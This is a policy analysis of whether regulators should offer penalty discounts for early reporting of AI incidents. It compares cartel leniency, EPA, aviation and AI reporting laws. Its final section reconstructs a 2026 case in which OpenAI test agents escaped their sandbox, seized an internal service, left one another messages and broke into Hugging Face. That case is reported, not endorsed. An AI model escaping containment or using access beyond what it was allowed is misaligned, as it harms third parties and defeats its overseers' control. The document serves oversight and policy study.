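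A successful leniency programme can also undermine itself, because an authority busy with the cases that companies bring to it may stop looking for others, and companies then have less reason to fear detection. A review that Lapenta cites found that immunity applicants had prompted all but two of the investigations behind the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017. Economic models that Lapenta describes suggest that leniency can even increase the number of cartels if it draws enough staff away from other cases.

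### When a developer might face a race

Each cartel member can reduce its own penalty by giving evidence against the others. A developer whose model breaks into another company's systems may have no partner who could report it. If only the developer's own staff know what happened, a discount for the first to report gives it no reason to hurry, because no one else is competing for the discount.

Developers might race to report a fault if several of them had it, for example because they used the same software to contain models during tests. Once one reported it, the regulator would probably question the rest. Raids on one cartel similarly prompt leniency applications from others that share a member with it. Of the 176 applications from such cartels that Zhou examined, 44% came within six months of a raid on another cartel.

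A discount that depended on the order of reporting would suit AI developers poorly. Each would be reporting its own incident, perhaps with a different victim, and the regulator would want the second report as much as the first. It would be better to give the full discount to every developer that reported before the regulator contacted it.

A supplier or an employee could also put the developer in a race to report first. A cloud company that hosted the model, for example, might notice the unusual traffic and report it to protect itself. The European Commission warns companies that if they delay, a whistleblower may report the cartel first and leave them without immunity. The US Department of Justice paid an antitrust whistleblower $1m in January 2026, its first such reward, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

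The effect on a developer could be large. Suppose twenty employees know about the incident, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it on any given day. The chance that at least one reports it is 9.5% a day. With a £10m base penalty, a £5m concealment penalty and a flat 50% discount, a day's delay would cost the developer £0.95m on average, compared with £0.1m if the daily chance of a report were 1%.

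### Pollution: 21 days from discovery

American penalties for breaking environmental law usually have two parts. One takes away what the company saved by breaking the law, and the other punishes the company. Under its Audit Policy, in its current form since 2000, the EPA waives the whole punitive part if a company finds a violation through regular audits or a similar system, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60. If the company finds the violation another way, the EPA waives 75% of the punitive part.

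Suppose a factory saved $1m by not installing a filter and faces a punitive penalty of $4m. It would pay $1m if its own audit found the problem, $2m if an employee noticed it by chance and the factory reported it in time, and $5m if an inspector found it first. Because the factory must still give up its savings, the waiver does not make breaking the rules profitable. Under the same rule, an AI developer that gained nothing from an incident would pay nothing if its own audit found it.

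The EPA starts counting when any employee, director or agent has good reason to believe that a violation has or may have occurred. Under a test this strict, a developer could still misdate its engineers' discovery, but it could not claim extra time because the news was slow to reach its executives or lawyers.

A single deadline gives a company little reason to report before the last day. If the developer could have its entire £10m penalty waived by reporting within 21 days, and the daily chance of outside detection was 1%, waiting would cost it £0.15m on each day before the last and £10.05m on the last. The EPA originally allowed ten days, but extended the limit to 21 after companies said they needed longer to decide whether they had broken the law. Those eleven extra days could matter a great deal when a river has been polluted or a password stolen.

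A company cannot use the policy for a violation that caused serious harm, that may have put people in imminent and substantial danger, or that repeats a recent one at the same site. It also gets no credit for reporting a violation that legally required monitoring would have revealed, or that an inspector or a claimant has already found.

The violations that companies disclose are often minor. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared cases under the policy with cases the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were more likely to involve missing reports or poor record-keeping, and less likely to involve emissions. This is partly because the policy excludes violations that cause serious harm. Companies also have more to lose by admitting to a toxic leak than to a late form, since neighbours may sue over the leak.

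A missing report can matter, because firefighters may need to know which chemicals a factory stores. But the number of disclosures is a poor guide to whether a discount is exposing serious problems. An AI regulator could receive hundreds of reports about small faults and none about the worst incidents.

Inspections seem to encourage companies to use the policy. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently been through an inspection or another enforcement measure, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Regulators do not choose sites at random, so inspected facilities may have had more to disclose. Still, the finding is consistent with the German evidence that people come forward when they think they are more likely to be caught.

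Disclosure can also reduce scrutiny, a benefit that is not in the policy. In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted their attention away from facilities that had disclosed violations. A company might therefore disclose a minor violation to keep inspectors from finding a more serious one. This does not seem to have happened on average, since the facilities that disclosed violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. But if a regulator inspects every company less because many of them report, companies may no longer fear detection enough to keep reporting.

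### Flight safety: reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about how low they could fly. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn everyone else.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can now report a near miss or any other safety problem to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts read the reports, warn the industry about urgent hazards and publish accounts without names.

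NASA date-stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter and returns it to them without keeping a copy. If the FAA later learns about the violation from another source, such as radar records, the pilot can use the stamped slip to prove they reported it in time. The deadline is ten days after the violation, or after the date when the pilot became aware of it or should have.

The FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rules, and the finding goes on their record, but it does not impose a fine or suspend the licence. The protection covers only inadvertent violations. It excludes accidents, crimes and conduct that suggests the pilot is unfit to fly, and it is not available to pilots whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

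A company that reports to its regulator gives up the chance of escaping altogether, but a pilot who reports to NASA keeps it because the report will not lead the FAA to them. In the model, the pilot's expected cost is p(F + L) for staying silent and p((1 − d)F + L) for reporting. Reporting therefore has the lower expected cost whenever there is any chance of detection and any discount, however large the outside losses are.

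Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call NASA's aviation safety reporting system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body other than the regulator. They argue that NASA's independence helped win the industry's trust. They also point out that a system for learning from mistakes often needs the opposite design to one for holding people to account, so a government that wants both may need two systems.

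The FAA system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, which suggests that pilots trust it. But nobody knows how many incidents go unreported, so we cannot tell from the number of reports how much the ten-day limit or the waiver contributes. Pilots also have a reason of their own to warn others about hazards, because they may meet the same hazards again.

Removing the names would be a serious drawback in a case like the developer's intrusion, because the other firm needs to know that somebody has copied its customer records, and the regulator may need to make the developer shut the model down. Readers might also guess which company an anonymous report described, since only a few build the most capable models. The NASA approach would work better for near misses, where no victim needs a warning and other developers mainly need to know what went wrong.

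### The aviation regulator's programme for companies

Airlines and other aviation companies can report their own violations to the FAA under its Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. They must report a violation as soon as they discover it and before the FAA hears of it from anyone else. A written report is normally due within ten working days. The violation must be inadvertent, and the company must stop it immediately and agree on a lasting remedy. The FAA then sends a letter of correction instead of imposing a penalty.

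A pilot's report to NASA is useful even if the FAA never learns who wrote it, but the FAA needs to know which airline has made a disclosure so it can check that the airline has fixed the problem. The airline therefore has to report before anyone outside the company detects the violation, whereas a pilot who reported in time can still use the NASA slip after the FAA has found the violation.

Southwest Airlines showed how such a programme can fail. In March 2007 it told the FAA that it had missed mandatory checks for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying them for several more days, which an FAA supervisor allowed. Two FAA inspectors later took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2m penalty in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5m the following year.

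Southwest had reported promptly, but passengers were still flying on aircraft that might have had cracks. A discount for AI developers would likewise have to depend on containing the model as well as reporting the incident. Someone other than the official handling the case would have to check that the developer had contained the model.

### Serious harm and the chance of being caught

The American environmental and aviation schemes are most generous when a violation has done little harm. The EPA excludes violations that caused serious harm, and the protection for pilots excludes accidents. A regulator can forgive a faulty record or a missed altitude in return for learning about it, but victims of a disaster would object if the company responsible paid no penalty, and the authorities would usually hear about the disaster anyway.

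Cartel leniency is the exception, since it can waive the whole fine for an offence that has cost customers millions. Competition authorities accept this because a cartel's victims often do not know they have been harmed, and because one member's evidence can convict the rest. The victims of a hidden AI intrusion do not know about it either, but there may be no other offender to convict, so a regulator that waived the whole penalty might punish no one.

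That is an argument for treating near misses and harmful incidents differently. A developer could receive a full waiver for reporting a model that tried to leave a test environment and failed, but only a partial one if the model got out and copied customer records. The difference should not be so large that developers start describing harmful incidents as near misses. The full waiver also should not cover every small fault, because the regulator would have to read all the reports.

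Neither kind of waiver would prompt many reports if developers felt safe keeping quiet. A developer acting alone has no accomplice who might turn it in, so these waivers would need surprise inspections or rewards for whistleblowers alongside them, as would a discount that ends once an outsider detects the incident.

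## What AI developers must report now, and the penalties a discount could reduce

A regulator can discount a developer's penalty only if the developer owes one. Most of the new rules on serious AI incidents penalize a company for failing to report an incident, not for having one. A developer that reports on time may therefore owe nothing, unless the incident shows that the developer broke another rule.

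Reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI are recent. Wei and Heim found that only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted them by November 2025, and China's duty to report to the government covered illegal content. According to CalMatters, a Stanford University group that tracks the industry found that only three of the 13 companies it had recently studied regularly reported incidents of their own accord.

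### California: 15 days for the gravest incidents

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

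The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), changes them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

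A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The developer whose model copied another firm's customer records would probably not have to report it under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1bn. The incident would count only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes. Because of this gap, the law did not cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

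OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California the following month to strengthen it. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Monitoring could lead to earlier reports even if the 15-day limit stayed the same, because the limit runs from when a developer discovers the incident.

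Monitoring also costs money. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay to its research. The article also reports an outside executive's view that smaller competitors might struggle to afford such measures, which would help OpenAI keep its lead.

The gap in reporting was still a concern in November. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi (2026) said California would need to make sure the government received enough information about serious incidents.

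SB 53 makes it easy to file a quick first report on the incidents it covers. The developer has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Because the developer can amend the report later, it can report before it has all the facts, as a company can with a marker in a cartel case.

The reports are exempt from public-records requests, though the state may share them with legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary. Confidentiality should reduce a developer's losses from bad publicity. But SB 53 itself does not require the developer to warn the victim, so a firm whose records a model had copied might not learn of the copying from a confidential report.

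### A $1m ceiling

SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1m per violation, depending on how serious the violation is. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that the state's attorney general enforces the law. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500m. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine if they fail to do so.

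A large developer can owe the penalty for failing to report, failing to publish required documents, making misleading statements about its risks, or breaking its own published safety framework. Only the last of these violations is likely to provide a base penalty for the incident itself. For example, if the framework promised to keep models under test off the internet, a model's escape might show that the company broke that promise.

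Suppose the base penalty is $1m for breaking the framework, failing to report would cost another $1m, and the outside losses are $5m. If the chance of detection is 40%, the reporting model from the first section shows that a developer would need a 320% discount to make reporting worthwhile. Even waiving the whole base penalty would be enough only if the chance of detection were at least 71%. California's penalty is too small for a discount to offset much of a loss that size.

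The law also does not reward developers for reporting well before the deadline. A developer faces no penalty for lateness whether it reports on the first day or the fifteenth. After that, the maximum penalty is $1m whether the report is a day or a year late, although a court might consider the longer delay more serious.

A Californian developer's better reason to report quickly may be that its own staff could report the incident first. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. Members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services too. These provisions make outside detection more likely, but the law offers whistleblowers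 no financial reward.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. She said it was based on California's law, and lawmakers planned to rewrite much of it to match California's wording, according to CalMatters. The governor's office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred. The maximum penalty would be $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

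New York's 72-hour deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that spends ten days deciding whether its logs show a reportable incident could argue that the 72 hours began on the tenth day. The higher maximum penalty for repeat violations gives a company more reason to avoid a second violation, but it doesn't reward early reporting of a first incident.

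Illinois has also followed California's approach, with SB 315. The differences between the states matter to a developer that must report the same incident in several of them, because one state's promise of leniency would not bind the others.

### The FRONTIER Act: 72 hours and a daily penalty

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace these state duties with a single national one. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. Its sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the ones the bill aims to override.

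The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California, but drops the requirement for death or injury from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. The bill does not define loss of control, but on a natural reading the term includes a model that breaks out of a test environment and enters another company's servers.

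The developer in the example would then have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, starting when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. If its engineers saw the copied records in the logs on Monday morning, the report would be due on Thursday morning, even if the executives were still debating what the logs meant. This test resembles the one in the EPA's Audit Policy, and gives a company less room to delay its determination than New York's wording does.

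The maximum penalty is again $1m per violation, but each day a violation continues counts as a separate violation, and the penalty applies to frontier developers of any size. A report that is ten days late could therefore bring a penalty of up to $10m. None of the other measures comes as close to tying the size of the penalty to the length of the delay. For a developer that has missed the deadline but still intends to report, each further day can add up to $1m, which has much the same effect as a discount that shrinks by $1m a day.

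The daily penalty can discourage a developer that has not decided to report from doing so. Suppose the developer is already 30 days late and expects outsiders to discover the incident in another 60 days, if they ever do. If it reports now, it faces a penalty of up to $30m. If it stays silent and is caught, it faces up to $90m. At those maximums, and ignoring outside losses, staying silent has the lower expected cost if the chance of being caught is below one in three. The bill gives a late developer no credit for coming forward.

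The daily penalty could also make a discount worth much more. The bill requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a developer violated its framework by running a badly isolated test environment for 90 days, the penalty could reach $90m. A 50% discount would save the developer up to $45m, compared with at most $0.5m for the same violation in California.

The bill's $10m penalty applies only to breaking an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could issue to suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that hid an escaped model would not owe the $10m unless it was defying such an order. The penalty can also accumulate daily, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

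### Who could promise a discount?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would receive the reports but could not sue for the penalties. The US attorney general would bring those suits. A state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports could also sue, unless the federal government had already sued over the same violation. In California, too, one office receives the reports and another seeks the penalties.

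Either arrangement would complicate a discount. A developer that reported an incident to the Under Secretary would want assurance that a state attorney general could not later demand the full penalty. The Serious Fraud Office can make a more credible offer because it both receives the reports and decides whether to prosecute.

The bill's confidentiality rules are also less clear than California's. Officials would have to restrict incident reports to staff with a specific need to know. But the bill explicitly exempts outside assessors' reports from the federal Freedom of Information Act, not developers' incident reports. Other exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets, might protect parts of the incident reports.

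The largest developers might find it hard to keep an incident quiet in any case. A company with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verification organisation and give it access to records and staff. If the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the finding to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Regular outside access should make incidents more likely to be detected, though the organisation might still miss a model's brief intrusion into another firm's servers.

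The FRONTIER Act remains a bill. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of mid-September, none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them contained incident-reporting requirements.

### The European Union: larger fines

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and for AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring. The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

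Companies that provide such models must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, without undue delay. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

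The Act does not define undue delay, but the Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 gives deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. For the first report, a signatory normally has:

| Type of incident | Days after learning of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
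| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 |

The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Like the PRA's Early Account Scheme, the Code separates the first notice from the full explanation. The developer in the example would have until Saturday to send its first report if its model's intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. It might dispute that classification, especially if the model was not yet on the market.

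The shortest deadlines are for incidents that may still be spreading, such as a failing power grid, where an early warning may prevent further damage. A fatal accident can be over by the time anyone reports it, although other users of the same model may still be in danger.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10bn, the maximum fine is €300m. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to report an incident. It can also fine providers of models with systemic risk for failing to assess and reduce that risk or to protect the models with adequate cybersecurity, and an escape could show such a failure.

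A discount could be worth much more under the European ceiling. Suppose a developer expects the full €300m fine and outside losses of €50m, with a 40% chance of detection and no extra penalty for concealment. Reporting would become worthwhile at a discount of 70%. If the developer expects a fine of only €15m, the necessary discount rises to 260%. The Commission has had the power to impose fines for only a few months, so developers have little basis for predicting where in that range a fine would fall.

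### Whether Europe counts a self-report

When national authorities fine companies over AI systems, Article 99 of the AI Act requires them to consider how they learned of the breach, in particular whether and to what extent the company reported it. They must also consider the company's co-operation and its efforts to limit the harm.

The rule for general-purpose models, in Article 101, is much shorter. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, whether the fine is proportionate and appropriate, and any commitments the company has made, including those in the Code of Practice. How the Commission learned of the breach is not a listed factor. The Commission could perhaps reduce the fine for a prompt report under the proportionality test. Reporting and fixing a fault quickly might also help indirectly, because a shorter breach should attract a smaller fine.

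Article 99, the European rule that expressly takes self-reports into account, does not cover the fines that matter most to developers of the most capable models. It also sets no percentage or deadline for a discount, much like the German law on confessions.

Article 99 also doesn't settle whether a company would earn credit for reporting the facts while denying a breach. HDI Global lost the PRA's larger discount because of that distinction.

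The Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents too, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths and the most widespread harms. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for some of these systems to 2 December 2027 and for the others to 2 August 2028.

### A voluntary exchange without immunity

In August 2026 a group of technology companies proposed a voluntary system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among its drafters. Their alliance has more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

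SAFE would clearly cover the example incident. Members would report any case in which an AI system entered another organisation's systems without permission or exposed confidential information. They would also report some near misses, and a system that kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. A developer would still have to report even if it had believed its model was running in a simulation.

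If the developer discovered the intrusion on Monday, it would have to tell the other firm as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, by Friday. Where appropriate, it would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, and it would explain its fixes within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for notifying customers of a credible exposure of their data.

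Members would also have to keep the evidence, including the instructions given to the model and records of the tools and passwords it used. An Nvidia executive compared this to an aircraft's flight recorder. A regulator running an early-disclosure discount could use such records to help establish when the incident happened and when warnings first appeared, though they might not show when an engineer understood those warnings.

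The SAFE proposal takes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as its model but leaves out the protection from penalties that pilots receive. Axios reports that it offers companies no formal safe harbour, which is legal protection for those that meet set conditions. Government agencies would join only as observers.

A SAFE report is also riskier for the company than an anonymised report is for a pilot, because a SAFE member has to contact the organisation its model harmed, which may then sue. In the reporting model, the discount is zero and disclosure triggers the outside losses, so the company loses less by staying silent unless detection is certain or it would face an extra penalty for hiding the incident.

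The alliance is relying instead on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about threats, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios there had been very little pushback. Companies have a reason to share because warnings from other members may protect them, but each would benefit from those warnings even if it withheld its own worst incident. Reporting an outside attack is also less embarrassing for a company than admitting that its own model attacked someone else.

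The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Its first deadlines are the end of December, for six companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and the end of January, for minimum standards on internal controls. Auditors might discover incidents that a company had kept quiet, but hiring them does not by itself commit the company to tell a regulator.

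### No discount for an earlier report

The main American and European measures differ widely in their deadlines and penalties, but none of them gives a developer a larger reduction for reporting sooner:

| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU rules for models with systemic risk | SAFE (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident, usually involving death, injury or more than $1bn of damage | Similar list, but any loss of control or unauthorised access to weights counts | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | Unauthorised access to systems or data, and some near misses |
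| First report | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Four business days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Under Secretary of Commerce | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | SAFE; affected organisations get separate notice |
| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m per violation per day | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | No legal penalty |
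| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests | Limited to staff who need to know, and states that opt in | Officials must protect confidential information | First report confidential; public account later where appropriate |
| Credit for reporting early | None | None | None specified | None |

New York's higher penalty for repeat violations does not change this, because it depends on a company's record, not on how quickly the company reports.

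A discount would also have to overcome two obstacles to voluntary reporting that Wei and Heim describe. Companies that expect a fine may not volunteer information to the authority that imposes it, and the regulator may be reluctant to receive reports that make it look ineffective. These obstacles do not rule out a discount, which is meant to make the fine deter reporting less.

American lawmakers have proposed legal protection for AI companies, but mostly not in return for prompt incident reports. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors in AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its model and update it within 30 days of discovering a significant new way the model fails.

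That deadline makes the RISE Act resemble an early-disclosure discount, although its protection is all or nothing. The Act would also reduce developers' losses from lawsuits. One objection is that victims would bear some of the cost, because an injured patient might be able to sue the doctor but not the company that built the faulty tool.

The FRONTIER Act also contains a safe harbour, but it protects the verification organisations. They would be immune from most lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed. They could also keep their licences after a model proved unsafe if they had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. The bill offers nothing similar to a developer that reports its own incident.

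Texas has gone further for some breaches of its AI law, which took effect in January 2026 and bans practices such as building systems to encourage self-harm. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through, for example, adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, even if it doesn't report the violation to anyone. If the attorney general finds the violation first, the company gets 60 days to correct it before the state can sue, so it may lose little by keeping quiet until the attorney general contacts it.

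## The OpenAI intrusion into Hugging Face: where the days went

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task on its own using software tools. The case is close to the example of the developer whose model copied another firm's records. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both published dated accounts, so we can estimate how many days an early-disclosure discount could have saved.

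Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team notices at around this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to agents misusing an internal service; on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's responders |
| 4–5 July | The service fails; responders find that agents have taken administrator control of it, and shut it down | OpenAI's responders |
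| 6 July | OpenAI reports the software flaw to the service's maker, JFrog | OpenAI and JFrog |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | OpenAI |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again and begin the attack | Nobody |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Nobody |
| 13 July | The intrusion ends | Hugging Face detects it at about this time |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes a notice | The public, but not whose agents they were |
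| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data | OpenAI does not suspect its own agents |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI knows its agents have misbehaved |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI's agents got into its systems on 11 July. Fortune (2026) dates the start of the intrusion to 9 July, while OpenAI gives 11 July as the date its agents first got data out of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's own timeline, which the blogger skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, runs from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. Hugging Face says the agents spent only about two and a half days inside its systems,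 and counting back from the last action puts their entry in the early hours of 11 July.

### Eight days, one day and one day

OpenAI announced its role ten days after the agents entered Hugging Face. It spent most of that time unaware that anything was wrong:

| Part of the delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to discover | Agents enter Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | 8 days |
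| Time to attribute | OpenAI's alert, 19 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, 20 July | 1 day |
| Time to decide | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, 20 July | Public announcement, 21 July | 1 day |

A discount that shrank with each day after attribution could have affected only the last of these ten days. Even that day mattered little to the victim, because OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the link. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and replaced some of the stolen credentials.

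Starting the clock at the alert on 19 July would have let the discount affect the two days that followed. It would also have avoided rewarding a slow investigation, which is a risk if the clock starts only when a developer concludes that its own model was responsible. But neither starting point would have shortened the eight days before the alert.

OpenAI could not have earned a discount that ended once an outsider detected the incident. Hugging Face said in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so it knew about the incident before OpenAI did. A regulator might still want to give some credit in such a case, since Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents had broken in.

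OpenAI's quick decision is also weak evidence of how it would treat an incident that nobody else had noticed. Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in their evidence and would probably have worked out the rest. In the first section's example of a flat discount, a day's delay cost the developer £0.1m when the daily chance of outside detection was 1%. At 50%, the same delay costs £5m, so the developer hardly needs a falling discount to make it report quickly.

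OpenAI's record of disclosing other incidents is mixed. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company disclosed on 20 July that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. But Mission Local reports that Reuters later tied OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed.

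Better monitoring could have saved far more time than a discount. OpenAI has since expanded a system that checks its models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. The company estimates, with hindsight, that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, at least nine days sooner than the real alert. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) presents the existing monitoring as inadequate because it failed to alert the researchers running the test.

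### A near-miss report on 5 July

A report about the July outage would have come before the intrusion. The internal service failed late on Saturday 4 July, and on Sunday the responders found that agents had taken control of it. That was six days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the intrusion, and the unauthorised internet access in May came more than six weeks before it.

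Existing deadlines might not have produced a report in time. California allows 15 days, so even if its law had covered the takeover, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. The 72-hour limit in the FRONTIER Act, which was not yet before Congress, would have required a report by 8 July, but only if OpenAI had regarded a takeover inside its own network as a loss of control.

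OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise on 5 and 6 July that agents had been leaving one another messages, or why that mattered. If so, a reward could not have prompted them to report the messages on those days.

But some of their staff did know. On 27 June, the responders traced the alert to agents using the internal service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) describes this as one of several warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

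A reward can influence someone who sees a warning and is deciding what to do, but not someone who never sees it. The advice of 27 June was a decision, even if the people who gave it did not appreciate the danger. So part of what looks like slow discovery was slow decision-making lower in the company. If the count starts at that alert, OpenAI took 24 days to go public instead of ten.

A discount could shorten this kind of delay if the time allowed for reporting started when any employee had good reason to suspect an incident, as it does under the EPA's rule for pollution. Executives would then lose money whenever a warning failed to reach them, which would give them a reason to make sure warnings got through.

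OpenAI did make one prompt report that week, when it told JFrog about the software flaw a day after finding the takeover. It needed no discount to do this, since security teams routinely report such flaws to the companies that can fix them. But the agents then got out through a different flaw. Other developers and a regulator would have learned more from knowing that the agents kept looking for ways out, which a report about one flaw could easily omit.

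A report would not have stopped the tests by itself. OpenAI resumed them on 7 July, after blocking the route the agents had used. If it had told a regulator on Monday 6 July, officials would have had five days to read and understand the report and persuade the company to wait. That is a lot to expect of an office that may receive many reports of near misses. A report would have been more likely to stop the tests if OpenAI could earn the reward only by keeping them suspended until somebody had checked the environment, much as the FAA requires an airline to stop a violation immediately.

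A report on 5 or 6 July might well have prevented the intrusion if that condition had been in place. Otherwise, it would mainly have warned other developers.

### How far the dates can be trusted

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its account of who understood them is hard to check. It commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research, which study the safety of advanced AI. According to Mission Local, the reviewers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated the incident.

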